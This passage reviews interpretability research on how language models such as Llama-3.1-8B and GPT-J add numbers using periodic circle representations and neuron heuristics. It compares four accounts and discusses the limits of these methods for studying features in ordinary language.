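Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described the representation of a number a in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B with nine values: a itself, and the sine and cosine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. For each period, the sine and cosine give the number a position on a circle, like the hand of a clock. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles. On the circle for T = 10, each unit is 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is the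 same position as 180°, the angle for numbers ending in 5.

They tested the description by replacing the model's activations for one number with the nine-value approximation. The real activations raised the logit of the right answer by up to 8.34, and the approximation raised it by up to 7.21. Principal component analysis with the same number of dimensions reached 6.13. It did better than the approximation on three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so the approximation probably leaves out part of how these models represent numbers.

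The most recent account is *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Goodfire and several universities. It tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model treated August as 8, computed 8 + 6 = 14, and then converted 14 to February. It used the same part of layer 18 for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums.

The evidence includes transfers between tasks. When the researchers moved the representation of the result from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Moving the representation from a question about months into a plain sum made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases. 9 and 21 both correspond to September but led to different answers, so the model had not converted the sum to a month at this point.

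The researchers traced the computation to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP, which form clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in the MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%. Steering was less convincing, because the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size. In *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article for general readers, Goodfire calls its story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The study covers one model and only questions that count forwards, and it doesn't explain how the model turns 14 into February.

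### Whether the accounts conflict

| Account | Unit of description | How the model finds the 5 in 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | CLT features | A "_6 + _9" feature excites "sum = _5" |
| Nikankin and colleagues | MLP neurons | Neurons for suitable patterns each raise the matching answers |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Circles in the residual stream | The angles for 6 and 9 add up to the angle for 5 |
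| Feucht and colleagues | Circles and the neurons that write to them | Clusters of neurons each compute the sum for one period |

These four accounts largely describe the same kind of computation in different units. For example, a feature for sums ending in 5 marks one position on the circle with period 10, and a feature for sums near 92 marks a broad region of the circle with period 100. In all four, the model computes several partial results in parallel, and only the right answer agrees with all of them. Feucht and colleagues connect two of the descriptions directly, since the neurons they study have simple periodic patterns and also write to the matching circles. Ameisen and colleagues report that some of their features have operand plots similar to those of Kantamneni and Tegmark's neurons.

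Some differences remain. Ameisen and colleagues found features that promote numbers beginning with 9 or with 95. The numbers below 1,000 that begin with 9 are 9, 90 to 99 and 900 to 999. This pattern isn't periodic, so a few circles can't describe it. Nikankin and colleagues similarly say that periodic features give only a partial view.

It is harder to tell whether the model itself uses a lookup table. A table stores 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 as separate entries, while adding angles handles every pair by one rule. The lookup features in Claude 3.5 Haiku may not show that the model uses a table, because a CLT feature can only add up its inputs and apply a threshold. The parallelogram constraint therefore forces a CLT to use intermediate features whatever the original model does. Llama's neurons are less restricted, because each one multiplies two separate readings of the residual stream. In 17 of the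 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found, one reading responds to the starting month or hour and the other to the number being added. A CLT trained on such a model would have to break a smooth rotation into pieces, which might look like entries in a table. Ameisen and colleagues say that CLT features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

An experiment could help decide between the two explanations. If the model stores separate entries, damaging the neurons most important for 6 + 9 should leave 7 + 8 mostly intact. If it adds angles, the damage should impair both sums. Existing results are mixed. Removing one type of heuristic did more harm to the matching sums, which suggests separate parts. But when Feucht and colleagues removed just the two neurons with period 2, probability shifted to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity across the questions about months, which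 suggests a shared part. The results also come from different models, and Claude 3.5 Haiku may not add the way Llama does.

Researchers also disagree about whether any of this counts as an "algorithm". Kantamneni and Tegmark use the word, and Nikankin and colleagues reject it because the model's heuristics don't work reliably on every sum. Ameisen and colleagues take a position in between. They found that the heuristics build on one another in a fixed order, and they propose "graph of heuristics" instead of "bag of heuristics".

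### What ordinary language lacks

Addition suits these methods unusually well. The researchers could run every prompt in the domain and place each one on a grid by its two numbers. They also knew the correct answer and several ways of computing it, so they could recognise a final digit or a magnitude when one appeared. The same "_6 + _9" feature is used in 200 different sums, so they didn't have to match different features across prompts, as they would with the many narrow features for "during".

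Most questions about language lack these advantages. For example, no one can list all the requests that a model might refuse, or arrange them on two axes. A researcher has to label refusal features from examples of text, the method that led to confusing "_6 + _9" with "sum = _5". Ameisen and colleagues note that a model may have dozens of gradations of refusal features. If two of them differ only on requests that the examples don't include, the researcher will give them the same label and put them in the same supernode.

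Small artificial domains could recover part of the advantage. For example, a researcher could ask for the capital, the largest city and the governor of each of the 50 American states and plot every feature on the resulting grid of 150 prompts. The plot would distinguish a feature for Texas from one for naming capitals and show which features respond to only one combination of state and question. However, it would describe the features only for these questions and this wording. A "Texas" feature is also active in texts about oil, music and football, which no grid of questions covers.
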